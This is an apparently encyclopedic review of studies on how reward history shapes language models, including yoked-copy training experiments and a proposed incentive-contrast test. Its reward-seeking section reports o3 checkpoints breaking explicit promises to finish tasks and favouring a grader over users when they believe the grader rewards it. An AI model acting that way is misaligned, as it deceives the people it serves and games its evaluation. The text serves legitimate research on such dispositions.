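*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapts an animal experiment to a language model's weights. In the original experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier (1967) put pairs of dogs in harnesses and gave them electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its "yoked" partner received shocks of the same number and duration, but pressing its panel did nothing. A day later, both dogs had to jump a low barrier to escape a shock. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks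 learned this as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs failed to learn it.

A weakness of the design is that the two dogs are different individuals. Schulz avoided this by using two copies of one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with identical weights at the start. In each round of a text game, the model answered A or B twice. Supervised training had already taught it to answer "B, then A". For the copy with control, that sequence earned a reward of 1 with 90% probability, and any other sequence earned it with 10% probability. The yoked copy received the other copy's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 of reward for answering B first, which stood for the effort of pressing the panel.

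Each of the 64 updates used eight rounds. The training procedure credited each round with its reward minus any cost, relative to the mean of the other seven (a leave-one-out baseline). Every update also included some supervised practice on a second game, which was the same for all copies. Over the course of training, the copies with control answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of their 4,096 rounds, and the yoked copies did so in 634.

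Schulz then kept only the weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game, with X and Y as the answers. Each of the four possible sequences was the correct one in a separate run. A copy's gain was its average performance over 32 updates minus its performance before the first update. The copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more than their yoked twins (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs. When the correct sequence was the same answer twice, which had never been the target of the rewards in the first game, the copies with control started slightly behind their twins but were about 10 to 12 points ahead after four updates. By the 16th update both copies were close to the maximum, so control affected how fast they learned but not their final performance.

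The advantage was 3.02 points across eight independently trained starting models and 3.90 points across four starting versions of a model about three times as large. It was smallest for the sequence "A, then B", which all copies had kept practising in the second game. For that sequence, the difference across the eight starting models was only 0.61 points, which could easily be chance.

The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than reference copies that had only the supervised practice, while the yoked copies gained about as much as the reference copies. The difference between the twins therefore came from a benefit of control. In the dogs, it came from the harm of lacking control, since the yoked dogs did worse than dogs that had never had a shock. An animal experiment adapted to a language model can thus give a similar difference between the twins for a different reason.

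Much of the benefit came from the answers that the copies with control had practised. Copies trained to imitate those answers, without the individual rewards, gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies. A second experiment therefore used 16 pairs of copies and fixed the answers in advance, so that both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order, with exactly two rewards for every eight rounds. One copy received both rewards after "B, then A", while the other received them in rounds chosen without regard to the answers.

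Each update therefore contained the same set of credits for both copies. A rewarded round counted as 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and an unrewarded one as 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. These credits always pushed the first copy towards the same answer, but pushed the second in a different direction each time, with no overall direction on average. The first copy then learned a new task faster, by 8.67 points (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45), and was faster in all 16 pairs. The new task had three steps with three possible answers at each, so neither copy could reuse the old sequence. Schulz leaves open whether the rewards had to follow the answers, or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect.

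In the first experiment, Schulz could predict the advantage from the weights before the new task began. The prediction used each copy's starting answers and a measure of how much a small change in its weights would change those answers. Swapping that measure between twin copies reversed the predicted advantage, while the starting answers alone predicted almost no advantage. Earlier large rewards likewise affected rats in a runway, but the effect showed only when the large reward returned.

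Neither experiment varies the baseline. Every copy that learned from reward used the same comparison with the other seven rounds, and no copy went from a large reward to a small one. The results show that a model's reward history can leave a trace in its weights that is not visible in its current answers, but they do not show whether subtracting an expectation contributes to that trace.

### Reward-seeking over a training run

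Faster learning is a disposition of a sort, but it is not a preference. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a lasting preference about reward itself. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers. "Contrastive" in their title refers to giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs, not to incentive contrast.

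Højmark and colleagues trained the two copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers put these beliefs into the weights because a capable model may recognise that a preference stated in the prompt is a test. They then gave both copies a task that neither could finish without breaking an explicit promise.

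The models came from different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At an early stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, later models also sided more often with the grader over users or developers on matters of style, such as the type of quotation marks, though the strength of this trend varied by test. The models' choices changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so the trend was not simply due to the models becoming more responsive to documents in general.

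These results bear on the dispute over Turner's essay. In 2022 he saw little reason to focus on the possibility that trained systems would mainly pursue reward, although he noted that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a model trained on text. The o3 models had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning began. The results also weaken what seemed the most basic difference between animals and models, which is that a model need not receive its reward as an input. A model can still form a disposition about reward, because it can work out from what it knows of the world what a grader is likely to reward.

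The tendency has no clear connection with contrast. A model may do what the grader rewards regardless of whether the reward is higher than expected or higher than another answer's. Højmark and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the tendency grows because tracking the grader's preferences increases reward in many different tasks.

The arithmetic of a simple softmax learner supports this reason. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers come from reasoning about the grader, and these answers receive 0.1 more reward than the rest in every type of task. The gap between the model's preferences for this strategy and for the alternative then grows on average by 0.018 step sizes per answer. If the strategy brought the extra reward in only one type of task out of ten, the gap would grow a tenth as fast. The baseline affects neither rate, so training without one should favour such a strategy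 just as much.

### An experiment that would test the analogy

These studies did not vary the baseline or the reward size during training, so they do not test the analogy directly. The design below would, but it is a proposal made in this reference, not a completed study. Its methods come from Schulz's experiments and animal research.

The first part is a reward shift. Copies of one small model learn a button game in which only one answer earns a reward. That reward is 10 for the copies that will be shifted and 1 for the unshifted controls. When a copy gives the rewarded answer 90% of the time, its first phase ends, and from then on the reward is 1 for every copy. The experimenter runs four versions: one with no baseline, one with a single running average of past rewards, one with a critic that shares no weights with the policy, and one with the average reward of eight answers to the same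 prompt.

Some ordinary features of training could imitate contrast or hide it. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. After a tenfold cut in reward, this estimate would at first make a shifted copy's steps about a tenth of the normal size, whatever the baseline. The experimenter should therefore reset the optimiser at the cut, as Schulz did between his two phases, and leave out clipping and any division by the spread of the rewards. They should also read each copy's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, and average them over many pairs. Large steps can produce an undershoot even when the average update is the same, so the experimenter should repeat the test with smaller steps.

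Two additions would show where an undershoot comes from. In some pairs, the experimenter replaces the shifted copy's running average or critic with its control's when the reward is cut. If the undershoot disappears, it depended on an expectation in the training software. If it remains, it must come from the weights or the model's input. This swap is impossible with rats. In other pairs, the prompts list the rewards from recent rounds, so that the model can detect the drop in reward, as an animal does.

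The second part uses a choice like the one Belke gave his pigeons. The experimenter trains new copies of the model on two pairs of answers, one pair worth 2 and 1 and the other worth 1 and 0.5, with equal numbers of trials and the same four baselines. The copies then choose between the two answers worth 1, without rewards or updates. The original model makes the same choice, to show any preference it had before training, and the experimenter varies which words stand for which answers.

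The three views predict different results:

| View | After the cut | Choice between the equally rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared learning rule | Undershoot and recovery with a running average or critic, none with a group average or no baseline | Preference for the answer with the poorer partner with a critic or group average, little or none otherwise |
| Emotion, memory or search | No undershoot with any baseline unless the prompt shows past rewards | No firm prediction |
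| Baseline only reduces noise | Average undershoot shrinks towards zero with smaller steps, but copies vary more with a running average or critic | Same direction of preference with all four |

The shared-rule predictions for the second part follow from defining credit as reward minus baseline. A critic or a group average compares each answer with its own partner, so the two answers worth 1 get different credit at first. With a single running average or no baseline, they get equal credit. The noise view predicts a preference in all four versions, because softmax credit is relative on average even when the training procedure doesn't subtract a baseline.

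The view that contrast comes from emotion, memory or search is mainly about animals, so it applies less to the second part. If that view is right, the model would show a contrast-like drop only where it can read about its earlier rewards. The type of baseline should not affect the drop, and the original model might show it too, because it has learned from text how people react to a loss.

For a simple softmax learner, the arithmetic already supports the noise view. A language model could still behave differently, because its answers share weights and a preference learned in one pair may not carry over to another. If the copies were indifferent in the final choice under all four baselines, relative credit would have left no preference that lasts beyond the original pairs, and Belke's result would be a poor basis for predicting how such models behave.

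A preference would still not show that the model had acquired a goal of doing better than the alternatives. The experimenter could test for that goal by giving each copy the choice already suggested for animals, between a smaller reward that is better than its alternative and a larger one that is not. The prompt would state all the amounts, and the original model's choices would again serve as the comparison.
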